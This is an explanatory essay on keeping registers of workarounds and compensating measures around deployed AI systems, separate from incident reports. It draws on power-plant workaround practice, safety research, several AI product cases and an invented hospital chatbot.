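# Recording workarounds and compensating measures around deployed AI systems separately from incidents

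## What compensating measures are and how they differ from incidents

A compensating measure is anything people add around a system to make up for a fault or limit they have not removed. The system can be a pump, an aircraft, a hospital computer or a language model. The fault or limit is called the underlying condition. For example, when the automatic drain on a power station's oil tank fails and an operator drains the tank by hand once a shift, the failed drain is the underlying condition and the manual draining is the compensating measure. The tank does not overflow and the station keeps running, but the drain is still broken.

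An incident is a dated event in which a system caused harm or crossed a defined reporting threshold. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A register instead lists the compensating measures now in force, each with an owner and a closing condition, which states when someone may remove the measure.

### Four kinds of measure around AI systems

Compensating measures around AI systems take one of four forms: a patch in code or in the system prompt, a filter on inputs or outputs, a changed procedure, or human checking and correction.

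The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a language model before the user's input, and adding a line to it is about the easiest patch to make. OpenAI described one such line in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, more often with each release. OpenAI traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward signal meant to encourage that style scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, and the habit then spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI repaired the problem by withdrawing the personality, removing the reward and filtering the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool.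 According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the line forbids the model to talk about goblins, pigeons and several other creatures unless the user's query clearly calls for them. The line is a compensating measure because the tendency is still in the model, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the line for anyone who wants to see it.

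Google's blocking of some AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, is an example of a filter. The Guardian found that summaries on the normal range for liver blood tests ignored variables such as age and sex, so readers could wrongly think their results were healthy. Google stopped showing summaries for those searches. The Independent reported that slightly different wordings, such as "lft reference range", still produced one. Storyboard18 reported that checks some hours later found no summary for any of the variations, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in its AI Mode. Blocking a summary doesn't change the model that writes it, so a measure like this protects readers only where the block applies.

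A changed procedure alters when, where or how people use a system without changing the system itself. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could run if there was a high risk of flooding on fast roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's recall letter (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes the tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy and lists the final remedy as under development.

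Human checking is the kind of compensating measure that outsiders find hardest to confirm. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that, after a run of outages, Amazon began to require a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. If The Decoder is right, the sign-off is a clear case of human checking, but no public evidence settles which account is correct.

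### Operator workarounds and temporary modifications

The power industry has used these distinctions for longer and has more exact terms for them. The *Operator Workaround Guideline* (2018) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body whose members are power companies, defines an operator workaround as operator action "taken to compensate for a degraded or nonconforming condition" in the design or operation of plant equipment. "Nonconforming" means that the equipment does not match its approved design, whether or not it has broken. The examples are filling a tank by hand because the automatic fill doesn't work, switching a sump pump on and off because its controller has failed, and emptying the barrel under an oil leak. *Operator Workarounds* (2002), an inspection procedure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses almost the same words but counts only conditions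 that complicate the operation of the equipment.

A temporary modification, which EPRI calls a temporary alteration or change, is a time-limited change to the system itself. EPRI's examples include electrical jumpers, disabled alarms, altered set-points and bypassed filters. EPRI notes that some companies use one name for both temporary alterations and operator workarounds, but says they are different and need separate processes, mainly because a temporary alteration often needs no operator to perform it. An electrician can fit a jumper and leave, but an operator workaround has to be repeated every shift by someone who also has to watch the plant and respond if something else goes wrong.

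Even EPRI's own guideline does not separate operator workarounds from temporary modifications perfectly cleanly. It uses a portable pump standing in for a failed sump pump as an example of an operator workaround, but it also lists "temporary pumps" among the alterations. Such a pump changes the plant and also needs someone to mind it. The distinction still carries over well to AI systems, where it depends on whether people or an altered part of the system compensate for the fault. Prompt patches and filters count as temporary modifications, at least when they are meant to be temporary. Changed procedures and human checking are workarounds in the ordinary sense, in which people do the work differently to get past a fault.

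The NRC also has a general term, compensatory measure, that is close to the sense used here. *Operability Determinations* (2019) describes it as an interim action that a plant's operator may take until the final correction is complete. Such a measure can keep working equipment capable of its safety function, monitor equipment so that staff can step in before it fails, or return failed equipment to a usable state. If the measure involves a temporary change to the plant or its procedures, the operator must assess how that change affects the rest of the plant, separately from the fault that prompted it. Similarly, a filter that blocks an AI system's wrong answers may also block right ones, which an assessment of the original fault would not reveal.

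### An invented hospital chatbot

In this invented example, a hospital runs a chatbot on its website that answers patients' questions, books appointments and sorts incoming messages into urgent and routine. The chatbot has four known faults or limits, and the hospital has one measure in place for each. If the hospital kept a register, it might look like this.

| Kind of measure | Underlying condition | Measure in force | Owner | Closing condition |
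|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the system prompt | The chatbot quotes fasting times from an outdated leaflet | A line forbids it to state fasting times and has it refer patients to their appointment letter | Web developer | Staff replace the leaflet and a set of test questions comes back correct |
| Filter on outputs | It sometimes gives an adult dose for a child | Software blocks any reply that contains a dose | Chief pharmacist | None; review every six months |
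| Changed procedure | It confuses two eye clinics with similar names | Patients of both clinics book by telephone | Outpatient manager | The supplier's fix passes a test on both names |
| Human checking | It sometimes files messages about chest pain as routine | A triage nurse reads every message that mentions chest pain | Head of triage | A new version files three months of stored messages correctly |

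The dose filter has no closing condition because the hospital does not expect any language model to be reliable enough on children's doses in the near future. The underlying condition is more a limit of the technology than a defect in this product. One reason to list the filter, even though it could be considered part of the design, is that a later model may not have this limit. Somebody should then ask whether the filter's benefit still justifies blocking correct answers.

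### An event and a state

Suppose that on 3 March the chatbot tells a patient she may eat until eight in the morning. She does, and the surgeon has to postpone her operation. The hospital files an incident report listing the date, patient, system, harm and action taken ("system prompt amended"). A manager closes the report two days later.

The compensating measure takes effect at about that point. From then on, the line in the prompt is always in force. When patients ask about fasting, the chatbot refers them to their letters, and as long as this works there is no event for anyone to report. The same is true of the Waymo restriction. It has a start date, but each time it keeps a car off a low-lying road on a wet night afterwards, there is no event to record.

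An incident report has no natural place for a compensating measure. It records when the incident happened, whom it harmed and how badly. A record of a measure needs to show whether it is still in force, what it makes up for, who looks after it and what would allow its removal, and these details can change long after the incident report has closed. An incident report usually offers at most a line for follow-up action. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review that draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, sets out seven dimensions along which such reporting systems differ, including who reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised and what follows a report. A standing measure could enter only under the last of these, as the consequence of an event, so a measure added before anything had gone wrong would not be recorded.

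The most widely used definitions leave slightly more room than this suggests. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. It defines an AI hazard in the same words, except that the harm need only be plausible, and it counts near misses as hazards. "Circumstance" could cover an ongoing state, so the chatbot's outdated leaflet is arguably a hazard, especially because the paper counts elements of a system's design and operating context as possible hazards. However, the paper gives a different reason for the wording, which is to allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. Even read generously, the definition covers the underlying condition, not the measure that compensates for it. Once the line is in the prompt,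 a conscientious member of staff could decide that harm is no longer plausible and that there is no hazard left to report.

Human checking is slightly harder to separate from incidents, because it does produce events of a kind. Each time the triage nurse finds a chest-pain message in the routine pile, the hospital has had a near miss, and a strict reporter would log every one. But by the twentieth message the nurse is likely to see these catches as her job and stop logging them, and a low incident count will then reflect her reading as much as the model's accuracy.

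### The life of a measure

People usually introduce a compensating measure under pressure to keep a service running, and whether they log it depends on habit and on whether they have somewhere to log it. In software, the log is often a code comment. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) examined comments in which developers admit to taking a shortcut, and found that 6.3% of the admitted shortcuts in software built on language models were workarounds for missing or unstable parts of the surrounding software. Shortcuts that nobody admitted to are not counted. One comment labels a piece of code a hack because no official tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads) was available for Claude 3. That comment records the underlying condition and implies a closing condition, but it has no owner, and only someone who opens the file will see it.

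After that, a measure can go one of three ways. In the best case, people remove it when they fix the fault it compensates for. In spring 2026, Waymo had trouble with closed freeway construction zones, which its software might enter and drive through at speed. Its safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had found and dealt with the root causes, according to a filing with NHTSA (2026). Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The restriction had a stated purpose from the start, so it was clear when it could end.

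Other measures stay in force after everyone has forgotten the reason for them. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for the prompts without owners, tests or documentation that pile up in language-model systems, and for phrasings "whose purpose no one remembers", such as a stray "IMPORTANT!!!" that nobody can account for. The paper notes that prompts are prone to this because they are in ordinary language and so look as if they explain themselves. In the invented hospital, the instruction never to state a fasting time is easy to read, but it doesn't mention the old leaflet that caused the trouble. Once the developer has left, a successor who finds the line can keep it and go on withholding information that may now be correct, or delete it and risk the original problem returning. If the leaflet is still wrong, the line has become an unrecognised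 compensation, which hides a fault without anyone responsible knowing.

Or the organisation may absorb the measure into normal practice, so that many people know about it but none of them regards it as a measure. EPRI warns that abnormal conditions left in place long enough "become the new normal". It describes plants where a workaround has lasted so long that newly hired operators qualified on the modified procedure, and the plant may have to retrain them when the equipment works as designed. The NRC tells its inspectors to look for a more official version, in which a plant adopts the workaround as its long-term answer to the fault and may then stop tracking it as a workaround. In the hospital example, after two years, reading the chest-pain messages would be in the triage nurses' job description and induction course, and the staffing plan would allow for it. If the supplier then delivered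 a version that sorted those messages correctly, the nurses would very probably go on reading them, because nothing in the job description connects the task to the fault.

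## Why successful compensation hides faults

An incident count shows how many faults got past the people and filters around a system. It depends on how well they work as much as on how often the system fails:

visible incidents = faults − faults caught

When people and filters catch more faults, the incident count can stay level or even fall while the system gets worse. The formula also overstates how well incident reporting works, because it assumes that every uncaught fault does harm and that somebody reports the harm.

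### When staff reach their limit

Suppose the invented hospital's chatbot now sorts messages for a group of hospitals, and nurses read everything it files as routine. A fault is an urgent message filed as routine, and the nurses can catch at most 1,950 faults a month. In January there are 1,000 faults, and the nurses miss 50. In February the supplier changes the model and the number of faults doubles. The nurses skip breaks, bring in colleagues and catch 1,950, so they again miss 50. In March there are 3,000 faults. The nurses can't catch any more than they did in February, so they miss 1,050.

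| Month | Faults | Caught | Incidents | Further faults the nurses could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| February | 2,000 | 1,950 | 50 | 0 |
| March | 3,000 | 1,950 | 1,050 | 0 |

Between January and February the chatbot's faults doubled, but the number of incidents did not change. In March faults rose by half and incidents rose 21-fold. A manager who had only the incident reports would look for a cause in March, although the model had already deteriorated in February.

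The incident count stayed level in February only because the nurses missed one fault in 40 instead of one in 20. At the old rate there would have been 100 incidents, and someone might have noticed. People can often check harder for a while, but they also miss more when they are tired, so a real count would probably rise slightly. Even that rise would be hard to detect, because with about 50 incidents a month, chance alone moves the total by about seven in either direction, and a rise to 60 would not stand out much.

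With a register entry, the manager would have known in January that the 50 incidents were those left after nurses had corrected the chatbot 950 times. If the entry had also included a monthly count of catches, the manager would have seen it rise from 950 to 1,950 in February, a month before the harm. A list of workarounds without counts would have helped less, because "nurses read the routine pile" was true in all three months. The useful figures are the number of catches, if the nurses keep logging them, and an estimate of the most they can manage.

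### Two filters in series

Now suppose that the chatbot produces 1,000 dangerous replies a month and that two automatic filters check its replies in sequence, each stopping 80% of the dangerous ones it receives. The first filter stops 800. The second stops 160 of the remaining 200, and 40 reach patients. An engineer who wants faster replies sees 800 blocks in the first filter's log and 160 in the second's, and removes the second filter as redundant. Incidents rise from 40 to 200 a month. Removing the first filter instead would have had the same effect, because the second would then have received all 1,000 dangerous replies and stopped 800. The logs differ only because of the order of the filters.

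The result depends on the filters missing different things. If both worked from the same list of forbidden words, the second might stop nothing that the first had let through. There would then be 200 incidents with both filters in place, and removing either one would change nothing. Every reply in the second filter's log would otherwise have reached a patient, so that log shows how many incidents the second filter prevents. The first filter's log doesn't show this for the first filter, because nobody knows how many of its 800 replies the second would have stopped. To find out, the engineer needs a removal test, in which staff take a measure away under controlled conditions to see what it was holding back. In 2025, Anthropic removed a supposedly unneeded workaround from the code that picks a language model's next word, and learned how much such a measure can hold back.

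The 40 incidents are also weak evidence about the model, because a model with 200 dangerous replies and one filter would produce 40 incidents too. Someone comparing two hospitals by their incident reports would rate the chatbots as equal, though one gives five times as many dangerous replies as the other.

### Capacity that runs out

The nurses' figures follow a pattern that Woods and Branlat call decompensation in their resilience engineering chapter, *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*. In decompensation, a system uses up its capacity to adapt as disturbances mount. At first its response grows along with the disturbance, so the result that people watch stays normal. Once the response reaches its limit, the result collapses, often quickly, because the disturbance is large by then.

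The same thing happens in a heated room. If a window slowly opens on a cold day, the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees by running the boiler harder, so the thermometer reading doesn't fall until the boiler is at full power. The increase in fuel use would show on the meter much sooner.

This theory therefore predicts that a register will give early warning if it tracks the effort behind each measure, and little warning if it only lists the measures. It also predicts that open measures are more dangerous together than individual reviews suggest, because they draw on the same people. Four measures that each take a nurse half an hour per shift look harmless one at a time, but together they take two hours. EPRI has the same worry about operators in power stations. The obvious answer is aggregate review, the periodic assessment of all open measures together, but it can miss a sudden rise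 in strain. If the chatbot's faults had jumped from 1,000 to 3,000 within a single month, there would have been no intermediate month like February in which to notice the strain.

### Success that removes the pressure to repair

Decompensation explains why managers may not see a fault, but they may also not act on one that staff report, for reasons Morrison (2009) explains in *The Problem with Workarounds is that They Work*. He spent 20 months studying an American engine plant that was adopting lean manufacturing, a set of production methods that relies on workers' ideas for improvement. The plant's underlying problem was that it had too few engineers and maintenance staff to carry out those ideas.

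Two things could close the gap between the work people wanted done and the work that got done. Managers could assign more support staff, but they first had to see the need, find suitable people and release them from other duties. Engineers could save time by designing changes without the machine operators, which they could start at once. Because this workaround took effect sooner, it closed much of the gap before managers felt pressure to add staff. Early results were good, with the share of finished parts in stock at or above target rising from 70% to 94%.

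The request for more staff then gradually disappeared from the team's own reports. Seven production workers gave plant management a 23-slide progress report. The request was one bullet point and took less than two minutes of the 30-minute session. The managers were so impressed that they arranged for the team to present to three more groups. By the time senior executives saw the presentation, it had 42 slides, and a customer's email praising the team had replaced the request.

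Some months later the plant had dropped several of the new practices and performance had declined. Morrison's explanation is that engineers who work alone don't teach the operators anything, so the operators' later ideas are worse, working together takes longer the next time, and the workaround becomes more necessary. The managers also had a reasonable case. One told Morrison that no plant would ever have enough maintenance staff to respond to every idea, so people had to choose. The published article, *The problem with workarounds is that they work* (2015), describes a workaround as both solving a front-line problem and hiding the weakness behind it.

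On Morrison's account, a register, unlike the slides, could keep the entry "engineers design changes alone because there are too few of them" after the presentation had moved on to good news. Nobody would have to ask for help at a meeting meant to celebrate. But a team that is proud of its results has little reason to write the entry. The theory therefore predicts gaps in the register where workarounds succeed best, unless someone outside the team also looks for workarounds.

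### Faults that everyone knows about

The work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan gives strong reason to think that even a well-known fault can come to seem normal. Her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger popularised the phrase "normalisation of deviance", the process by which departures from a standard become ordinary. Her *System Effects* compares that accident with the loss of Columbia 17 years later. Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in Challenger's booster rockets, for years before one failed. Pieces of insulating foam had also been striking shuttles for years before one fatally damaged Columbia. Both problems were well known at NASA.

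Vaughan asks how engineers came to define the problems as acceptable. Some flights with damage were followed by flights with less, which convinced the engineers that they had fixed the cause. Some damage went beyond what they had accepted before, but in circumstances so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Other damage occurred so often that it began to look normal for a shuttle. Each flight set the standard for judging the next. Compensation also played a part in this acceptance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and how NASA came to accept the risk because the repeated fixes seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning.

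The people meant to stop this depended on the people who had got used to it. NASA vetted each launch in a four-tier review, but the upper tiers relied on the project engineers' analysis, and safety staff heard about a problem only if the engineers had classed it as serious. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", and it didn't require anyone to conceal anything.

The commission that investigated Challenger found that NASA's tracking system had let flights continue despite O-ring erosion, without any record of waivers or launch constraints. Afterwards NASA reviewed every problem on its list of critical items and set up data systems to record all anomalies and follow their trends. Columbia was still lost to a problem that was on record. This isn't a clean test of record-keeping, because NASA did not give its new safety office the independence the commission had asked for, and budget decisions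 by the White House and Congress undermined other reforms. But it suggests that a record does little if the people who have grown used to a fault also decide what the record means.

On Vaughan's theory, it would therefore be better to set a limit for each measure in the register at the start and compare later figures with that limit rather than with the previous month's figures. If the hospital chatbot's mistakes grow by 5% a month, no month looks alarming next to the one before, but the monthly number doubles in a little over 14 months.

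### Why people may not write a workaround down

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) describes how an individual arrives at a workaround. A person with a goal meets an obstacle, thinks of ways around it, and weighs their costs, benefits and risks, including the risk that a monitoring system will detect the workaround. The person then picks one and carries it out. Some of the consequences are local, and others occur in parts of the organisation that the person may never see.

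Several of the cases Alter collected show how workarounds hide faults. Some engineering analysts knew their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered the pipes as cold. Anyone who checked the results would have found nothing wrong, and only the analysts knew the software was faulty. Staff at a telephone switching station disabled battery alarms because of false alarms, and this contributed to a power failure that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers. A child welfare service that could not finish complex assessments within the required seven days invented a new category, "Review Initial Assessment", that let the work continue without appearing late.

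Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, apply the same steps to generative AI. A university team wanted staff to be able to ask Microsoft Copilot questions about spending on staff development. Tests showed that the transaction log, which would pass 35,000 rows a year for one faculty, was more than the model could take in at once. A co-author wrote a script that condensed the log into short reports for Copilot to use. The researchers see this as completing an unfinished product, not as breaking the rules, but concede that such fixes obscure the system's limits. This is a single case reported by the person who built the fix, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not test it.

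If people weigh the risk of detection, they will record harmless workarounds in a register that managers use to find culprits, but leave out the questionable ones. They may also make false entries. In another of Alter's cases, a quality control group made staff fill in project planning forms, and people sometimes entered invalid data to gain time. Alter's theory therefore predicts that people will work around the register itself if it takes more effort than it saves or exposes those who use it.

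### Corrections that make repair harmful

In software, a compensating measure can also turn a genuine repair into a new fault. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls this problem a correction cascade. When a team has a model for one task and needs to solve a slightly different one, it trains a small model to correct the old model's output instead of training a new model for the task. Another team may then add a correction on top of that. Eventually the stack can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any one part makes the whole worse.

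Successful compensation hides faults because each correction fits the errors of the layer below. Suppose a model predicts waiting times ten minutes too long, and a clinic subtracts ten minutes from each prediction. When the supplier repairs the model, the clinic's predictions become ten minutes too short. Staff who look only at the final figure will conclude that the update is bad and go back to the faulty version.

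Sculley and colleagues recommend teaching the original model to tell the cases apart, or accepting the added burden of a separate model. They also warn about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Such systems may well contain corrections of their own. This suggests that a register has to link each measure to its underlying condition, so that whoever repairs the fault knows which corrections to remove at the same time. It also suggests that the register will still miss corrections in undeclared systems.

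### The case for everyday adaptation

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, thinks compensation mainly helps ordinary work go right, whereas the theories so far treat it mainly as something that conceals trouble. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he calls the traditional approach Safety-I. It tries to have as few things as possible go wrong, and it studies failures. Safety-II tries to have as many things as possible go right, and it studies normal work. Procedures and designs never quite fit real conditions, so people adjust all the time, and the same adjustments that usually prevent accidents sometimes lead to them.

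In the January figures above, the nurses' reading prevented 950 of 1,000 possible incidents. In hospitals, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory attributes workarounds to poorly specified working conditions, limited resources and emergencies, none of which better software would eliminate. Alter's review quotes researchers who consider local workarounds "constitutive elements of working technologies". Workarounds can also show an organisation what to improve. According to *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014), people who study compliance see workarounds as failures of control, while people who redesign processes see them as an important source of improvement.

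Safety-II implies three warnings about a register. If it tries to hold every adjustment, it will never be complete, and trying to complete it will take people away from their work. If managers treat its length as a measure of failure, they may close entries by abolishing checks that keep patients safe. A long register may also mean that a department's staff notice a lot, not that its equipment is poor.

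These are good objections to a badly run register, but they don't remove the need for one. Adaptation can outlive its usefulness, as in a factory case that Alter cites. Engineers put in a temporary manual workaround while they solved problems with a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on it and prevented the engineers from dismantling it, so the factory never got the full precision out of the machine. A rough test for what belongs on the list is whether anyone could repair the thing that people are adjusting to. A supplier could repair a chatbot that misfiles messages about chest pain, but there is nothing to repair when a nurse telephones an anxious patient instead of writing back. Some cases, such as the filter on drug doses, fall in between.

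Hollnagel and Woods helped found resilience engineering together, and their ideas are compatible. Adaptation keeps a system working, but the capacity to adapt can run out. The disagreement is about what managers should do with a list of workarounds once they have it.

### What theory cannot count

None of these theories can show how common hidden faults are. Vaughan began with two disasters at one agency, and nobody investigates an organisation that lives with anomalies for decades without an accident. Morrison studied one plant. Alter built his theory from more than 300 articles, so he drew on workarounds that somebody had noticed and thought worth describing, and he found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but never tried. He also says that many of the articles lack the detail needed to confirm that his steps apply in full. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing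 Workarounds*, add that researchers have used "workaround" to mean different things, which makes some theoretical conclusions doubtful.

The 1,950 catches and the 80% filters are invented. Real systems may be far below the point where staff run out of capacity, or just short of it. Estimating how close they are would require counts from organisations that list their compensating measures whether or not anything has gone wrong.

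## How power plants record operator workarounds

Power plants keep lists of operator workarounds. A 2018 EPRI guideline describes how to run one, and by 2002 the NRC had a procedure for inspecting how nuclear plants handle workarounds. EPRI's investigators searched the literature and interviewed staff at several member companies, mostly at plants that burn coal, gas or oil. Plants don't have to follow the guideline. The NRC's procedures instruct its own inspectors and apply only to nuclear plants, but companies that run reactors can learn from them what inspectors will look for.

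### From alarm to closure

EPRI divides the handling of a workaround into eight steps: identify the problem, discuss solutions with a supervisor, assess the risks, choose a solution and get approval, implement it, document it, communicate it, and restore the equipment. It then works through an example from a plant where a turbine's lubricating oil overheats.

The plant is at full load when the control room operator gets a high-temperature alarm. The operator asks a colleague out in the plant to investigate, and sees that the regulator valve for the cooling water is already at 100%. EPRI wants staff to agree on what the problem is before anyone treats the symptoms. The turbine has two oil coolers. The idle one is clean, but the plant's procedure allows a swap only when the unit is offline, so the two operators discuss other ways to cool the oil. They can't get colder water. They could reduce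 the unit's output, but the grid needs full load. They could also open a manual valve that lets cooling water bypass the regulator. The shift supervisor approves this, and the team sees little risk that it will trip the unit (shut it down suddenly). If the risk were higher, EPRI would have them consult the people who schedule generation, because on some days it makes more sense to stop for repairs than to work around a fault.

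The operator in the plant opens the bypass until the temperature is normal and the alarm clears. Both operators and the supervisor then write the workaround in their own logs and add it to the plant's list. They also put instructions on the status boards to check the oil temperature whenever the load changes and at least every two hours, and to close the bypass by hand if the unit trips. The supervisor considers the extra work together with the other open workarounds and decides the shift can manage it. Somebody files a work request, marked as a workaround, to clean the cooler in use.

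Incoming staff read the list at each change of shift. Nobody can clean the cooler while the unit is running, so the job goes on a list of work for the next short-notice outage. After the cleaning, operators check whether they still need the bypass. If they do, they go back to the work order. Otherwise they return the valves to normal, restore any procedure they had changed, and archive the entry. EPRI also advises having an engineer look for ways to stop the problem recurring, such as a regulator valve with a wider range or more frequent cleaning.

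EPRI then supposes that the alarm sounds again after a few days. The bypass is already open, so only worse choices remain. Staff can swap the coolers while the turbine is running, after rehearsing the steps because a mistake could trip the unit, or they can cut output. This is a small example of decompensation, Woods and Branlat's term for exhausted capacity. A shift that has read the log will at least know why it can't use the bypass to fix the problem again.

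In a second EPRI example, the electric motor that turns an air preheater fails, and the operators switch to a backup motor that runs on compressed air. The backup is part of the plant's design, but EPRI lists it as a workaround because someone has to check its oil and drain its moisture trap twice a shift. By the same test, a hospital that went back to an older chatbot while the supplier repaired the new one would list the switch only if it gave staff extra work.

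### What the log forms contain

EPRI publishes two sample forms. The first is a description log for tracking a workaround until someone repairs the equipment. The second is a logbook page that the shift fills in when it starts the workaround.

| Subject | Description log | Log book |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | Equipment deficiency, as the reason for the workaround | Definition of the problem; systems affected |
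| The measure | Description of the workaround | Solution chosen |
| Risk | Safety, environmental, generation or other | Safety, environmental, unit reliability or equipment damage; special cautions |
| People | Responsible discipline or sponsor; trade needed for the repair | Who approved it; who implemented it |
| Time | Date identified; estimated date of resolution | Date, time, unit and shift; expected duration |
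| Repair | Corrective action required; notification and work order numbers | Work order number |

Staff can complete either form when the only problem is an equipment fault, and there is no field for harm or for an incident number. Both forms have a field for the work order, so a reader can trace the measure to the repair that should end it.

Neither form has a field for how often an operator must act or how long it takes. A supervisor who wants to know the total load on operators has to ask them, although a figure like this would have given early warning in the hospital example. The forms also have a field for the expected end date but none for the closing condition. EPRI's flowchart partly makes up for this by having operators confirm that the repair has removed the need for the workaround before they archive the entry.

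A sample procedure that EPRI reprints from a member company defines an operator workaround inconsistently, first as an action that operators take and later as "an equipment or program deficiency". A list of actions shows what people are doing to keep the plant running, while a list of deficiencies would largely repeat the maintenance backlog.

### Age limits and total burden

EPRI advises every plant, even a small one, to put one person in charge of the workaround process. That person reviews all open workarounds every week, reassesses their combined risk, and considers how much work they add for operators. The same person is often also the maintenance gatekeeper, who helps decide which repairs come first. Someone in both roles knows which workarounds are a strain and can move their repairs up the schedule.

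Between weekly reviews, the shift supervisor judges the burden of workarounds and must notify managers if it gets too high. EPRI calls the burden unacceptable when operators are so busy with workarounds that they can't finish their normal rounds or would be slower to respond to an emergency. On those rounds, operators often see, hear or smell a developing fault before an instrument registers it. EPRI gives no formula for adding up the burden. Some companies rate each problem on a grid of likelihood and consequence, but EPRI warns that two or three low-risk workarounds can combine with other failures to cause a major accident. It reports that stations, especially nuclear ones, sometimes schedule an outage because the open workarounds together have become too risky.

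EPRI found that some plants count the workarounds on each unit and track their age, and in some cases managers require additional justification for any that is more than 30 days old. The sample procedure is more lenient and says no workaround should be over a year old unless the plant plans to resolve it at the next planned outage. Requiring justification after 30 days makes someone defend a measure that might otherwise just continue, but it also gives a busy supervisor a reason to close the entry early or not to open one.

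These limits suit equipment that somebody can repair. The invented hospital's filter on drug doses makes up for a limitation that no supplier expects to remove soon, so requiring a fresh justification every 30 days would produce a dozen nearly identical ones a year. The six-monthly review in the hospital's register probably suits that kind of measure better.

### What the NRC inspected, and when it stopped

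The 17 January 2002 version of the NRC's procedure 71111.16 dealt only with operator workarounds. The NRC inspected them because they can make tasks more complex during an emergency and leave operators less time, and because none of its performance indicators measured this. It called a workaround "risk significant" if the underlying condition could make core damage or a large early release of radioactivity more likely when operators failed to carry out the workaround effectively.

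Inspectors reviewed individual workarounds that they came across in other inspections. Twice a year they also had to review the cumulative effects of workarounds on the reliability and availability of each system, the possibility of faults in several safety systems at once, and the operators' ability to respond correctly and in time. The NRC budgeted 27 to 37 hours a year for a site with one reactor.

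The procedure listed features that make mistakes more likely, such as actions that contradict past training, differ from the way similar equipment works, or take place in poor conditions. It also included a warning to inspectors about workarounds that a plant had formalised as its long-term corrective action and might therefore have stopped tracking. Suppose an automatic valve is unreliable, and the plant permanently changes its operating procedure to have an operator open the valve by hand. The plant can then regard the problem as solved and take the workaround off its list. The operator still has to open the valve, so a review that covers only open entries will underestimate the total burden.

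The NRC withdrew the procedure on 5 January 2006. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 06-001* (2006), a working group had looked at how inspectors spent their time during the first five years of the agency's oversight programme, and the NRC deleted the procedure because of "generally satisfactory industry performance in this area". The agency kept the review of cumulative effects as an annual sample under procedure 71152, which covers how plants find and fix problems.

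In December 2014 the NRC moved its review of workarounds again, to procedure 71111.15, which covers whether faulty equipment can still do its job. The NRC warned in *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2014) that too many workarounds, or workarounds with complex steps, raise risk by making operators less effective. Two years later it deleted the requirement to inspect at least one workaround. *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026, uses the term only as a name that a company may give to measures in which people do by hand what equipment should do automatically. The NRC wants companies to resolve such measures quickly.

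Over 14 years, a review that inspectors had to carry out twice a year became optional. That may have been a sensible use of limited hours, but the 2006 notice gives no figures for the satisfactory performance, and the inspections the NRC cut were presumably part of the evidence for it.

### Records outside the corrective action programme

Staff at a nuclear plant report problems through its corrective action programme, and managers use it to rank, investigate and correct them. NRC inspectors rely heavily on the programme but don't assume that it records every problem. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2024), the edition of procedure 71152 that took effect in January 2024, has inspectors review trends twice a year and include issues that a plant may have documented outside the programme. Its examples include lists of major equipment problems, repeated maintenance jobs,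 departmental "problem or challenge lists", audit reports, system health reports, and workarounds or other issues that make operators' duties harder.

Inspectors can also pick cases to study from standing orders, temporary logs, operators' logs and work requests for long-standing problems. The NRC suggests that they look for signs that a plant has come to accept a fault, such as a decision to use equipment as it is, a relaxed acceptance criterion, a reduced safety margin or repeated work orders for the same problem. A formalised workaround might leave the same signs after it is no longer listed. The NRC strengthened its reviews of long-standing issues in 2003, after its task force examined the lessons of Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel.

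If one part of the organisation reports hardly any problems, the procedure also treats this as a possible warning that its staff are setting the bar for reporting too high. One suggested interview question is whether staff have informal ways of dealing with issues outside the official programme. An operator who gives an example may well be describing a workaround that isn't on any list.

### The list, the programme and event reports

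Nuclear plants also send licensee event reports to the NRC. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.73, sets out what the licensee, the company that holds the reactor's licence, must report. These reports are the industry's closest equivalent to the incident reports that AI developers and regulators discuss.

| Record | What leads to an entry | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Workaround list | Operators start to make up for faulty equipment | Staff confirm the repair and return the equipment to normal |
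| Corrective action programme | Staff report a fault, an error or a departure from requirements | The company completes a correction that deals with the original problem |
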